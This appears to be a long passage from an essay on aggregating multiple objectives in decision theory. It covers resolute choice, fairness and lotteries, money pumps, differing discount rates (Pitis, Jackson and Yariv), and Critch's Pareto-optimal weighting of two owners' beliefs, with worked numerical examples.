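Bob does not get the job, and a trader offers to let the couple switch from Atlanta to Boston for a fee of 0.1 units of utility each. A naive couple accepts because Boston after the fee gives (3.9, 6.9), with a product of 26.91, compared with 18 for Atlanta. It could have chosen Boston without the fee. A resolute couple still counts the California branch, which contributed 3.2 to Alice's average and 16 to Bob's. Switching would bring the averages to 3.98 and 17.38, for a product of 69.17. Keeping Atlanta gives 73.04, so the resolute couple declines.

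Foresight alone would not protect the couple from exploitation. A sophisticated couple knows that it would accept the trader's offer and end up with 69.17. So before the news arrives, each partner will pay the trader 0.1 units to stay away, because Atlanta after that fee still gives 4.3 × 16.5 = 70.95. The resolute couple has no reason to pay, because it can turn the offer down when it comes.

Garrabrant does not think that every part of an agent should accept losses in one situation in return for gains in another. Imagine someone who gives two thirds of the weight to doing good and one third to playing video games, and who may be in any of five equally likely worlds. An hour of work does 1 unit of good in the first world, 2 in the second, and so on up to 5. If both aims are averaged over all the worlds, the best plan is to play all the time in the first two worlds and work all the time in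 the other three. But the person wants to play in the world they are actually in, and someone in the fifth world gets nothing from games played in the first. Garrabrant therefore splits the wish to play into five objectives, one for each world. The best plan then leaves some time for play in every world, with more work where work does more good. The agent spends none of its time working in the first world, and a half, two thirds, three quarters and four fifths of it in the second to fifth.

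### The weights that a kept plan implies

At the point the couple has chosen, Alice's expected utility is 4.4 and Bob's is 16.6. A small gain for Alice therefore raises the product by 16.6 times the gain, while a small gain for Bob raises it by 4.4 times the gain. Near that point, the product rule behaves like a weighted sum that gives Alice's utility about 3.8 times the weight of Bob's.

The plan also maximises that weighted sum among all available plans. If another plan had a higher weighted sum, the couple could raise the product by following it with some small probability, so the original plan would not have been the best. This is the conclusion of Armstrong's theorem, with the weights derived from the rule. Because a weighted sum adds up across branches, each choice in the plan also maximises the sum with the same weights. With no job in California, Atlanta scores 3.8 × 6 + 3, or about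 26, and Boston scores 3.8 × 4 + 7, or about 22.

Within one fully specified problem, a resolute agent with a rule of this kind acts like an agent with fixed weights. But those weights depend on the whole problem, including the probabilities the couple started with. If California had never been a possibility, the couple would have chosen Boston, where the expected utilities are 4 for Alice and 7 for Bob, and Alice's implied weight is only 1.75 times Bob's. Atlanta gives Alice 2 units more than Boston and gives Bob 4 fewer, so it is the better choice only if Alice's weight is more than twice Bob's.

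The weights do not always determine the choice. Suppose the chance of California is 20 per cent. The couple's best plan is then to hold a lottery if Bob does not get the job, with a 25 per cent chance of Atlanta and a 75 per cent chance of Boston. This plan gives expected utilities of 4.4 and 8.8, for a product of 38.72, compared with 38.4 if they plan on Boston for certain and 35.84 if they plan on Atlanta for certain. The implied weights are 2 to 1, and with those weights the two cities tie at 15. The resolute couple breaks the tie by holding the lottery and following its result, as planned, but an agent that knew only the weights would have no reason to do either.

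Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, give a general result about when such ties cause problems. They show that, for an agent that keeps to its plans, the acceptable plans in each decision tree are exactly those that maximise expected utility, for some utility function that may differ from tree to tree, only if the agent satisfies betweenness. Betweenness means that if the agent is indifferent between two gambles, it is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. An agent that wants balance on average violates this, because it can be indifferent between (9, 1) and (1, 9) but prefer a coin toss between them to either one.

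Gul and Lantto recommend restricting the theory of rational choice to preferences that satisfy betweenness. They suggest that Machina's story about the mother is about fairness, and so perhaps matters less to a theory of choice under uncertainty. That is reasonable for a person choosing among gambles for money, but the minimum and product rules are meant to provide fairness among objectives.

### What a resolute agent needs

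A resolute agent needs a point from which to plan. Suppose three couples have the utilities above, and none of them can now move to California. The first couple never had a chance of moving there, the second had a 20 per cent chance and the third had an 80 per cent chance. All three can now choose only between Boston and Atlanta. But if each keeps the plan it would have made at the outset, the first moves to Boston, the second holds a lottery between the two cities and the third moves to Atlanta.

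Sometimes an agent has no earlier plan to keep. Garrabrant imagines that the couple had a firm offer in California and never compared the other cities before the offer was withdrawn. They could still ask what they would have planned if they had thought about it. The answer depends on how likely California seemed, but in this case any chance above about 43 per cent leads to Atlanta. It is harder to say how far back an agent should go. The couple could imagine planning on the day of the job interview or on the day they married, and the two plans may differ.

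The agent must also remember closed branches. For an SER agent this takes little memory, because the formula u(c + px) uses only one number per objective and one probability. The couple needs to remember 3.2, 16 and 20 per cent. If it forgets them, it will compare the cities afresh and pay the trader to switch.

These numbers are enough only if the agent knows what it would have done on the other branches. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and then chooses (9, 1) or (1, 9). Under the minimum rule, one best plan is to take (9, 1) on heads and (1, 9) on tails, and the other is the reverse. If the agent follows the first plan on heads but would have followed the second on tails, it takes (9, 1) either way. Its average is then (9, 1), which scores 1 instead of 5. Gul and Lantto show that, among agents that keep to their plans, only those that satisfy betweenness can safely combine parts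 of equally good plans.

This makes planning take more computation. Etchart-Vincent notes that the agent cannot work backwards from the last choice in the usual way and may have to compare whole plans, whose number grows very quickly. With ten possible events and two options after each, there are 1,024. If the rule is smooth and favours balance, a planner can use the implied weights to avoid some of this work. It can solve the problem by ordinary methods for one set of weights, check which weights its rule implies at the result, and adjust until the two agree. It must still work out any mixture needed to break a tie.

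Finally, the agent needs a way to handle options that it did not foresee. Suppose that after the couple settles on Atlanta, a friend offers them a house in Denver, worth 5 to Alice and 6 to Bob. If they ignore the California branch, Denver's product of 30 is higher than Atlanta's or Boston's. With that branch included, Denver scores 4.2 × 17.2 = 72.24, just below Atlanta's 73.04, so they stay with Atlanta.

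Hill (2013) argues in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* that dynamic consistency concerns only the contingencies that the decision maker envisages and plans for. By that standard, a couple that reconsidered everything when Denver came up would not be inconsistent. But a trader could easily exploit the couple by making offers it had not thought of. Machina's formula prevents this by scoring the new option together with the old branches.

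However, the formula cannot correct mistakes about those branches. Suppose the couple learns, after Bob has lost the job, that he would have disliked it and that California was worth only 8 to him. If they correct their record, the plan for Atlanta scores 4.4 × 7 = 30.8 and the plan for Boston scores 4 × 7.8 = 31.2, so they should now move to Boston. If they keep their plan instead, they still go to Atlanta. Updating the record therefore lets anyone who can change their beliefs about California, where they will never live, steer their choice.

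## Whether outcomes that did not happen should count

The resolute couple's choice between Boston and Atlanta depends on a job in California that Bob will never have. A couple with fixed weights would ignore that job once it fell through, because an outcome that can no longer happen doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks the remaining options. Much of the disagreement between the two views is therefore about whether something that could have happened, but didn't, can be a reason to choose one option over another.

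### A fair chance at something indivisible

The best-known argument that outcomes that did not happen can count comes from the economist Peter Diamond, who objected to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, retell it with a government that has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. The government can give the good to A or toss a fair coin for it. It cares equally about both citizens, so it is indifferent between A and B having the good. Independence then implies that the toss is no better than giving the good to A. Many people disagree, because only the toss gives B a chance.

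Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, use a donated kidney and two patients with equal claims to it:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | A gets the kidney | B gets the kidney |
| Don't toss | A gets the kidney | A gets the kidney |

The two options lead to equally good results whichever way the coin lands, so a principle called state dominance implies that they are equally good overall. Most critics of expected utility theory accept that principle, but anyone who prefers the toss must reject it or describe the results differently.

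An SER agent with a rule that favours balance agrees with Diamond. An ESR agent does not, unless its return vector records whether each party had a fair chance. In *Inequality and Uncertainty*, Adler and Sanchirico (2006) compare two policies for Janet and John, who start out equally well off. One has an even chance of raising either Janet's or John's well-being by 900 units, and the other raises both by 400 for certain. If we apply the minimum rule to average gains, the gamble scores 450 and the certain policy scores 400. If we apply it to each outcome, the gamble scores 0 and the certain policy still scores 400. Adler and Sanchirico conclude that a policymaker who cares about equality of well-being should judge the outcomes, even though this sometimes means rejecting a policy that everyone expects to gain from.

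Stefánsson takes the other side in *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*. He argues that if two people differ only in how likely they are to die, it is better to raise the survival chance of the person in greater danger. Standard views that score only outcomes cannot accommodate that judgement.

If, as Diamond argues, a toss is better than giving A the good, it seems that a toss should still be better after A has won. The government would then keep tossing and never hand the good over. The mother in Machina's story stops after one toss only because she still counts the chance Benjamin already had.

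### A welfare function that stops after one toss

Epstein and Segal show that a decision maker can value fair chances without tossing forever. They keep Harsanyi's premise that each person maximises expected utility, and they require society to prefer a lottery whenever somebody prefers it and nobody disprefers it. They also require society's ranking to be continuous. In place of independence, they ask society to satisfy two other conditions:

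- **Mixture symmetry.** If society is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't matter which of them gets the larger probability in a mixture. A one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second is as good as the reverse. This is weaker than independence, which would make every mixture of the two equally good.
- **Randomisation preference.** If society is indifferent between two lotteries, but somebody prefers the first and somebody else prefers the second, then an even chance of each is better than either. This contradicts independence, under which the even chance would be exactly as good as either lottery.

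They prove that society meets all these conditions exactly when it maximises a quadratic function of people's expected utilities that increases with each of them and favours balance. For two people treated alike, an example is

W = A(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂

where A is at least 0 and below 1. If having the good is worth 1 and not having it is worth 0, then with A at 0.5, giving it to one person scores 0.5 and tossing a coin scores 0.75. As A approaches 1, W approaches (U₁ + U₂)², which ranks policies as a simple sum does. When A is 0, W is twice the product of the two expected utilities, so the SER agent with the product rule is a special case.

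The theorem doesn't support every rule that favours balance. The minimum, for instance, violates mixture symmetry. (10, 4) and (4, 5) both have a minimum of 4, but a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second averages (6, 4.67), while the reverse averages (8, 4.33), so the two mixtures have different minimums. The theorem also doesn't cover the product of three utilities, because it is cubic.

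Epstein and Segal update W after each chance event so that it still takes into account the outcomes that could have happened but did not, much as Machina does. They use this to explain why society shouldn't toss again. In their example, two people must share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Each person values health at 10, the first unit of money at 2 and the second at 1. Society maximises the product of their expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money.

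Person 1 wins the toss. Society could now divide the money as planned or give it all to person 2.

| Division of the money | Utilities | Product | Updated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit each | (12, 2) | 24 | 172 |
| Both units to person 2 | (10, 3) | 30 | 156 |

An agent that maximizes the product alone would compensate the loser, but one that maximizes the updated function, U₁U₂ + 12U₁ + 2U₂, would follow the original plan. Person 1's utility gets the larger extra weight because, on the branch that did not happen, person 2 would have had 12 and person 1 would have had 2. The updated function is still quadratic, so it meets the same conditions as before, but it no longer treats the two people alike.

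Harsanyi also objected to artificial lotteries because birth and life history already distribute advantages at random. He asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal reply that their view does not call for a second lottery after a natural one. Suppose that surgeons could exchange organs between people without risk or cost. When somebody's kidney fails, a government could leave that person with the failed kidney or pick a person at random and force an exchange. A utilitarian government would be indifferent between these options, but on Epstein and Segal's view the forced exchange makes things worse, because the two people no longer have equal claims to a healthy kidney once chance has decided whose fails.

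This reply works only if society agrees on when its history began. Epstein and Segal say their model does not fix the starting time or people's weights at that time. In another of their examples, a country must conscript either a person with green eyes or an otherwise identical person with blue eyes. Society should hold a lottery if it thinks the two still have equal claims, but if it has a rule of conscripting people with green eyes and treats birth as the lottery, it should apply the rule. The welfare function is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine which view of history is right.

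### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

The money pumps in *Money-Pump Arguments* rely on separability, which resolute agents reject. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and argues that none is a good answer to the pumps. The coin tree illustrates these versions, since the agent planned to take (9, 1) after heads, but its rule, applied afresh, ranks (4, 4) higher.

| Version | What adopting the plan does | Gustafsson's main objection |
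|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | The agent takes (9, 1) although it prefers (4, 4) | Choosing against one's overall preference is irrational |
| Revision | The agent comes to prefer (9, 1) | If it has to change its preferences to be safe, there was something wrong with them |
| Constraint | The agent can no longer take (4, 4) | Planners remain able to depart from their plans |
| Second-order | The agent still prefers (4, 4) but has a higher-order preference for keeping plans | Its overall preferences should already include that one |
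| Fine-grained | The agent prefers (9, 1) as planned to (4, 4) against the plan | Having made a plan is not in itself a reason to keep it |
| Conservative | The agent keeps the plan unless it prefers to deviate | It does prefer to deviate, so this doesn't help |

A defender of the counter-preferential version can argue that keeping the plan is better than never having adopted it, since the plan averages (5, 5) and stopping at the start would have given (4.5, 4.5). Gustafsson answers that this comparison no longer applies when the agent has to act. After heads, the agent is choosing between (9, 1) and (4, 4), and prefers (4, 4).

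The revision and constraint versions also change the original problem, because adopting a plan that alters what the agent wants or is able to do is an extra option at the start. Even if we add that option, its drawbacks may be so large that the agent is better off not taking it, and then the pump works as before.

Machina's agent is closest to the fine-grained version, because it prefers (9, 1) once it takes the whole tree into account. Gustafsson discusses two things such an agent might care about. One is keeping the plan for its own sake, but its reasons for making the plan may have lapsed. The other is not having been money-pumped, but an opportunity that has already gone is a sunk cost. He says it is irrational to pay for something you could keep for free, but it need not be once that thing is no longer free.

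The mother fits neither description. She refuses to toss again because Benjamin has already had an equal chance, and she need not care about her plan as such. Under Gustafsson's own rule, two outcomes count as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. So "Abigail has the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail has the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes unless it is irrational to care about the difference. Gustafsson acknowledges that restrictions on what an agent may care about go beyond purely formal decision theory. His restrictions on caring about old plans and sunk costs are plausible, but they give little reason to think that caring about fair treatment is irrational.

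### When keeping a plan goes against no preference

What an agent gives up by being resolute also depends on the money pump. The philosopher Elliott Thornley notes that an agent with cyclic preferences can escape a pump only by choosing against a strict preference at some point, while an agent with incomplete preferences can escape without doing so. Preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, the agent neither prefers one nor is exactly indifferent between them.

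For example, suppose an agent has no aggregation function and ranks return vectors only by dominance. It holds (4, 4) and may swap it for (9, 1), since neither dominates the other. It may then swap (9, 1) for (4, 3) for the same reason, which leaves it with one unit less of the second objective than it started with and no more of the first. It can avoid this loss by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. This policy never makes it act against a preference, because it does not prefer (4, 3) to (9, 1).

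In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson rejects a policy of this kind. He argues that when the agent faces the last swap, none of its remaining options dominates the worse one, and the better option it once had should no longer concern it. He adds that avoiding pumps cannot be the whole argument for the policy, since an agent with complete preferences avoids these pumps too. But his objections show at most that the agent may rationally accept (4, 3). It may also rationally refuse, and an agent that always refuses loses nothing.

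The SER agent in the coin tree is in a harder position, because after heads it must either act against its strict preference for (4, 4) or follow Machina in scoring the whole tree.

### Chances as part of what an agent values

A more direct reply to Gustafsson is that the chances themselves can matter. The philosopher John Broome would add the fairness of the procedure to the description of the outcome, which makes Diamond's preference consistent with expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but warn that it must be clear exactly how to redescribe outcomes, and that doing so may lead to contradictions.

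They prefer a theory in which chances are goods that people can value in themselves. A patient may value an even chance of a kidney more than half as much as she values the kidney itself. If a kidney is worth 1 to each of two patients and an even chance of one is worth 0.6, a coin toss provides 1.2 in total and giving the kidney to one patient provides 1. A planner who adds up what each patient gets would then prefer the toss. *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson 2015) similarly extends decision theory to counterfactual possibilities, so that the value of what happened can depend on what could have happened instead.

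Lotteries can also prevent favouritism, which is a reason to use them even for someone who does not value chances. In 1841 a seaman named Holmes helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck. The judge at his trial said that the crew should have drawn lots, partly to guard against partiality. This also explains why a toss should be final, since someone who may toss again until he gets the answer he wants is as free to play favourites as someone who never tosses.

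*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that the case against non-linear agents conflates different accounts of an agent's ends. Hammond's argument requires an agent both to choose what it likes best among the options still open and to end up with what it would have chosen at the outset, but neither account makes the agent irrational for failing to do both. If its ends concern the prospects still open, taking (4, 4) after heads serves them, even if it once planned otherwise. If its ends concern the prospects it had at the outset, it should take (9, 1) and need not choose what now looks best. The paper adds that if only outcomes matter, accepting a sure loss is a real failing, but the agent can avoid it without adopting separable preferences.

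If we treat prospects as ends, we lose grounds for criticizing some refusals of a free benefit. In the paper's example, someone tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy. She could add free candy to the prize if the friend on her left wins. She may refuse because this would make the friends' prospects unequal, although nobody would be worse off. If her desire for equal prospects is one of her ends, we cannot call the refusal irrational.

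SER agents have to count outcomes that did not happen. Under the minimum rule, a coin toss between (8, 0) and (0, 8) averages (4, 4) and scores 4, so the agent prefers it to a certain (9, 1), which scores 1. Yet both results of the toss score 0, so the agent is sure to end up with something it ranks below what it turned down. Since the toss can't give the agent an outcome it likes better, we can defend the choice only if the agent cares about the average itself.

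### An experiment with lottery tickets

In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people behave like Machina's mother, in experiments with 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego. In each task, 20 lottery tickets determined which of two poor Kenyan families would receive a $10 donation. A computer had already assigned ten of the tickets, and the participant divided the other ten.

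Suppose the computer gives family A eight tickets and family B two. A participant who wants the families to have equal chances gives two of their own ten tickets to A and eight to B. The researchers then draw the winning ticket. If it is one of the participant's ten, the researchers say so, without revealing which, and let the participant divide those ten again. Someone who wanted the chances to be equal from the start should keep the original division, because dividing the tickets five and five would raise A's chance, as judged before the draw, from 50 to 65 per cent.

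Most people divided them again anyway. In a group of 71 who had no warning that they could revise, 78.9 per cent of participants changed at least one allocation, and together they changed 68.3 per cent of their allocations. Across the four main groups, which had 239 people, the most common pattern was to equalise the overall chances first and then switch to five and five, which happened in 44.3 per cent of cases. In 17.2 per cent, participants equalised the overall chances and kept to that, as the mother would. The switch remained the most common pattern among people who had already made choices both before and after learning whose ticket had won.

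Most of these choices reflected a real preference rather than indifference. In another group, the researchers offered to enlarge the prize if participants gave all ten tickets to the family they had favoured less. People refused an extra 10 cents in 75 per cent of cases and an extra $5 in 47 per cent. An ESR agent that cares equally about the families, and only about who gets the money, would have taken the extra 10 cents, because only one family wins however the tickets are divided.

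Andreoni and colleagues considered three kinds of people, who would differ in whether they wanted to bind themselves and in what they planned.

| Kind of person | Would they give up the chance to revise? | What would they plan for their own tickets? |
|---|---|---|
| Wants equal overall chances but changes their mind after the news | Yes, if they see it coming | Keep the first allocation |
| Follows a rule of treating the families equally in whatever choice is at hand | No, they want to be free to revise | Divide them equally |
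| Resolute | They don't mind either way | Keep the first allocation |

To test the demand for commitment, the researchers let 72 people experience revising their choices and then offered them the chance to give up the option to revise. They gave it up 40.6 per cent of the time, kept it 30.2 per cent of the time, and were otherwise indifferent. Although these totals seem to favour the idea that people change their minds and know it, those who had switched from equal chances to five and five at both earlier opportunities chose commitment only 17 per cent of the time and kept the option to revise more than half the time. Those who had never revised chose commitment more than 65 per cent of the time, and the researchers suggest that many of them just wanted to avoid entering their choices twice.

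A separate group of 46 people wrote instructions in advance for what to do if one of their own tickets won. They divided the tickets equally in 57 per cent of these instructions and equalised the overall chances in only 16 per cent. Participants were therefore planning to do what a naive SER agent would do only after changing its mind. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that some people are inconsistent over time, but that the most common attitude is a stable preference for a simple rule of equal treatment. When participants explained their revisions, several said they had used the same logic as before, and none mentioned a conflict.

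### What evidence about people can settle

No experiment of this kind can show that outcomes that did not happen should count. In the forum exchange, Gustafsson dismissed an appeal to people's behavior, arguing that many people may be irrational. That is a fair reply if the question is what rationality requires.

The experiment is evidence about what people value. Most participants accepted Diamond's view that equal chances matter, but not the mother's view that a past chance still counts once the result is partly known. A resolute agent acting for them would overrule the instructions they had written in advance. Andreoni and colleagues could not tell whether participants missed the conflict or saw it and dismissed it. Researchers could find out by showing people the 65 per cent figure before they revise. If most then left their tickets unchanged, the mother's view would have more support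 than the original choices suggest.

For many SER agents, however, an outcome that did not happen on one occasion will happen on another. A company that processes videos every day and takes (9, 1) on heads and (1, 9) on tails will average about (5, 5) over a year. If heads comes up on Monday, the company will still get (1, 9) on some other day. It can count that (1, 9) as part of its actual results, without valuing chances in themselves.

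In a decision that happens only once, (1, 9) never occurs. The case for counting it then depends on whether the chance of it was worth something to someone. A patient who loses a fair draw for a kidney can reasonably care that she had a chance, and so can people who depend on power or irrigation. If no such person stood to gain from the outcome that did not happen, an agent making a single choice has little reason to accept a lopsided result for the sake of an average it will never receive.

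## Whether fixed weights are themselves consistent

The advantages of fixed weights depend on the objectives sharing one discount rate and one set of beliefs. If either condition fails, an agent can change its mind, need memory and pay without getting anything in return, even though its rule is linear.

### Playing today and working tomorrow

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example of an agent that either plays or works each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so play tomorrow is worth half as much as play today. Work gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later anyway and a day's delay matters little. The agent adds the two discounted totals with equal weights.

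| Plan | Play | Work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent re-plans tomorrow, counting from the new day, it gets the same four sums, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

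Foresight does not help the agent. Suppose it knows which day will be its last. On that day it will play, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. The day before, it knows it will play tomorrow whatever it does now, so it again compares 0.5 with 0.3 and plays. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Only a resolute agent plays once, starts work and gets the full 3.20.

A trader can exploit the change of mind without chance events. Today, the agent values a day of work tomorrow at 0.27 and a day of play tomorrow at 0.25. If it has booked play for tomorrow, it will pay up to 0.02 to switch to work. Tomorrow it will value play at 0.5 and work at 0.3, so it will pay up to 0.2 to switch back. It will then have paid twice and ended up with its original booking. A sophisticated agent would refuse the first switch. But if it has already booked work, it will pay today to stop the trader from offering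 play tomorrow.

The standard multiobjective model rules this out by giving all objectives the same discount factor. The value of every future reward then shrinks at the same rate, which economists call exponential discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that any other kind of discounting can make preferences inconsistent over time, leaving it ambiguous which policy is best. Pitis's agent discounts each objective exponentially, but the sum of two exponentials with different rates is not exponential.

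### Pitis's theorem

Doubling the weight on work would make this particular agent consistent, because work would then be worth more than play on every day. Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights works in general. The theorem concerns preferences over what will happen if the agent follows a given policy from a given state. It keeps Harsanyi's premises of expected utility and Pareto indifference, and adds dynamic consistency for each objective and for the agent overall. It also requires that the method of combining objectives work for any objectives that satisfy expected utility and dynamic consistency, and that every objective affect the result.

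If there are at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two, no overall preference meets all these requirements. The theorem also assumes that preferences depend only on the current state and what can follow it, which makes the rewards Markovian.

The proof calculates the same quantity in two ways. Expected utility and dynamic consistency together imply that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. With Pareto indifference, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the agent's overall value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with the same weights in every state. Now take two ways of continuing after the same action. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between them on the two objectives, measured after the action. The agent's preference between them before the action has this strength:

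w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂, if we discount each objective and then add

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂), if we add the objectives and then discount the sum

The two must be equal. By mixing policies in the right proportions, we can find a pair of continuations for which D₂ is zero and D₁ is not, so γ must equal γ₁. For another pair, D₁ is zero and D₂ is not, so γ must also equal γ₂. Both objectives must therefore have the same discount factor, but the theorem allows them to differ.

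### Letting the weights change

Pitis's repair lets the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. After one day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Starting work now scores 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing for another day first scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts work. These scores are the original 3.20 and 3.18 minus the 0.5 the agent has already received, so it ranks the plans as it did on the first day.

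The agent needs to store only one extra number per objective, rather than its full history. If the discount factors never change, these numbers depend only on how much time has passed, so a clock is enough. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1991) proves that, with finitely many states and actions, an agent maximising a sum of rewards with different discount factors has an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the time, and that stops changing after a certain point. "Play once, then work" is such a policy. The best stationary policy, always working, is worth only 3.00.

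A clock is also easier to supply than the record of accrued rewards that non-linear agents need under ESR, because an agent can keep time after deployment even if it no longer receives rewards. A clock helps with learning too. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) compares two methods for learning with non-exponential discounting, and the one that let its policy change over time reached high returns faster than the earlier, time-inconsistent one.

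The repair lets the first day's preferences determine all later ones. After ten days, the weight on work is about 357 times the weight on play, and the agent will never play again. That is reasonable for someone carrying out a plan, but less so if each period belongs to a new generation with its own preferences. Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, which mixes a little of the current generation's weights back in at every step. The agent is then no longer strictly consistent. In one test, where each step keeps 98 per cent of the accumulated weights, the agent plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step. By the first day's standards this is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for playing once and then working forever.

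### A household with two discount rates

Economists had found the same problem in group decisions. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a household of two people who enjoy the same things but discount them differently. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. The household maximises the sum of their utilities and must choose between 10 units of utility each on one day and 15 each on the next.

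| When the first option arrives | 10 each on that day | 15 each a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 + 10 = 20 | 7.5 + 12 = 19.5 |
| Tomorrow | 5 + 8 = 13 | 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35 |

If the first option arrives tomorrow, the household plans to wait for the 15, but when tomorrow comes, it takes the 10. Constantine's share of the sum shrinks faster than Patience's, so the household is more patient about choices further in the future. Jackson and Yariv prove that every weighted sum has this present bias if it gives positive weight to people with the same utility function but different discount factors.

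Such differences are probably common. Jackson and Yariv cite an analysis of Canadian couples which suggests that when a husband is 65, his wife's remaining life expectancy is about 50 per cent longer than his.

Jackson and Yariv's main theorem covers any smooth rule, not just weighted sums, that respects unanimous preferences and meets their definition of time consistency. It shows that such a rule must follow one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's, so an agent can't solve the problem by replacing the weighted sum with a product. Pitis's theorem excludes even this dictatorship, because it requires every objective to make a difference. Jackson and Yariv don't need the independence axiom, because their setting involves no chance events.

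Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that this definition of time consistency is too strict. It requires the group to keep to its plans, but it also requires the group to rank future options by the same formula on every date. They call the second property time invariance. If the group gives it up, it can keep to its plans without a dictator. It must make each person's weight proportional to

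(starting weight) × (discount factor)ᵗ

where t is the time since the start. This is Pitis's repair again. On the second day, Constantine's weight is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8, so 10 each now scores 13 and 15 each a day later scores 13.35. The household waits, as it planned to.

Millner and Heal argue that changing weights can also be fairer. In their example, the twins Ada and Bertha receive an inheritance on their 60th birthday, and a planner divides it equally. Ten years later, Ada, who is impatient, has spent much more of her share than Bertha. A planner who applied equal weights again at that point would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, while one whose weights had changed with the twins' discount factors would leave the money where it was.

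The second planner can also describe her weights as constant, because applying her changing weights to what each twin has still to come gives the same choices as applying constant weights to each twin's total since the birthday. Pitis's agent similarly runs into trouble because it resets the starting date each day while keeping the weights the same.

Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal reply that each planner made only one-off choices. The experiment shows that people's rankings change when both options move to later dates, but no planner had the chance to abandon a plan.

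### Two owners who disagree about the facts

Differences in belief cause a similar problem. In an example from *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 30 units of utility from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The robot will see the cake as either red or green before it decides. Alice is 90 per cent sure it will see red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will see green.

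If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake after red and Bob the whole cake after green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

With equal weights, the robot also prefers the bet at the start, by 27 to 20. But once it has seen red, it prefers to split:

| Division after red | Alice | Bob | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
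|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 30 | 15 | 3 |

If a contract already binds the robot to the bet, it will give a trader 1 unit from each owner's share to replace the bet with an equal split. It would do the same after green, so each owner ends up with 19, although the robot could have split the cake from the start and given each 20.

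No other fixed weights solve the problem. If Alice's weight is below one third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever it sees. If her weight is above two thirds, it gives her the whole cake. Between those values, it always splits the cake. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot could use the colour to break ties, but Critch shows that one owner would still expect no more than 20.

The last column of the table shows the solution. The robot multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to what it has seen, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, judged by each owner's own beliefs, exactly when there are starting weights such that every choice maximises

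w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂

Here Pᵢ is the probability that owner i gave to the observations so far, given the robot's actions, and Eᵢ is the utility that owner i would now expect from the choice. Over time, the robot gives more weight to the wishes of whoever predicted its observations better.

The proof uses an imaginary coin toss that determines both whose beliefs about the world are correct and whose utility counts, with the starting weights as the probabilities. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises expected utility in this imaginary problem. As the robot makes observations, it updates its belief about the coin by Bayes' rule, and the updated probabilities are the new weights. If the owners have the same beliefs, P₁ always equals P₂, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

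Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built such an agent and tested it on a simulated frozen lake. One owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves would slip. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. Each success multiplied the second owner's weight relative to the first's by 0.8, so after eight it was about 17 per cent of its starting value. In a test on a slippery lake, the agent's first move slipped. The first owner had believed this impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero at once.

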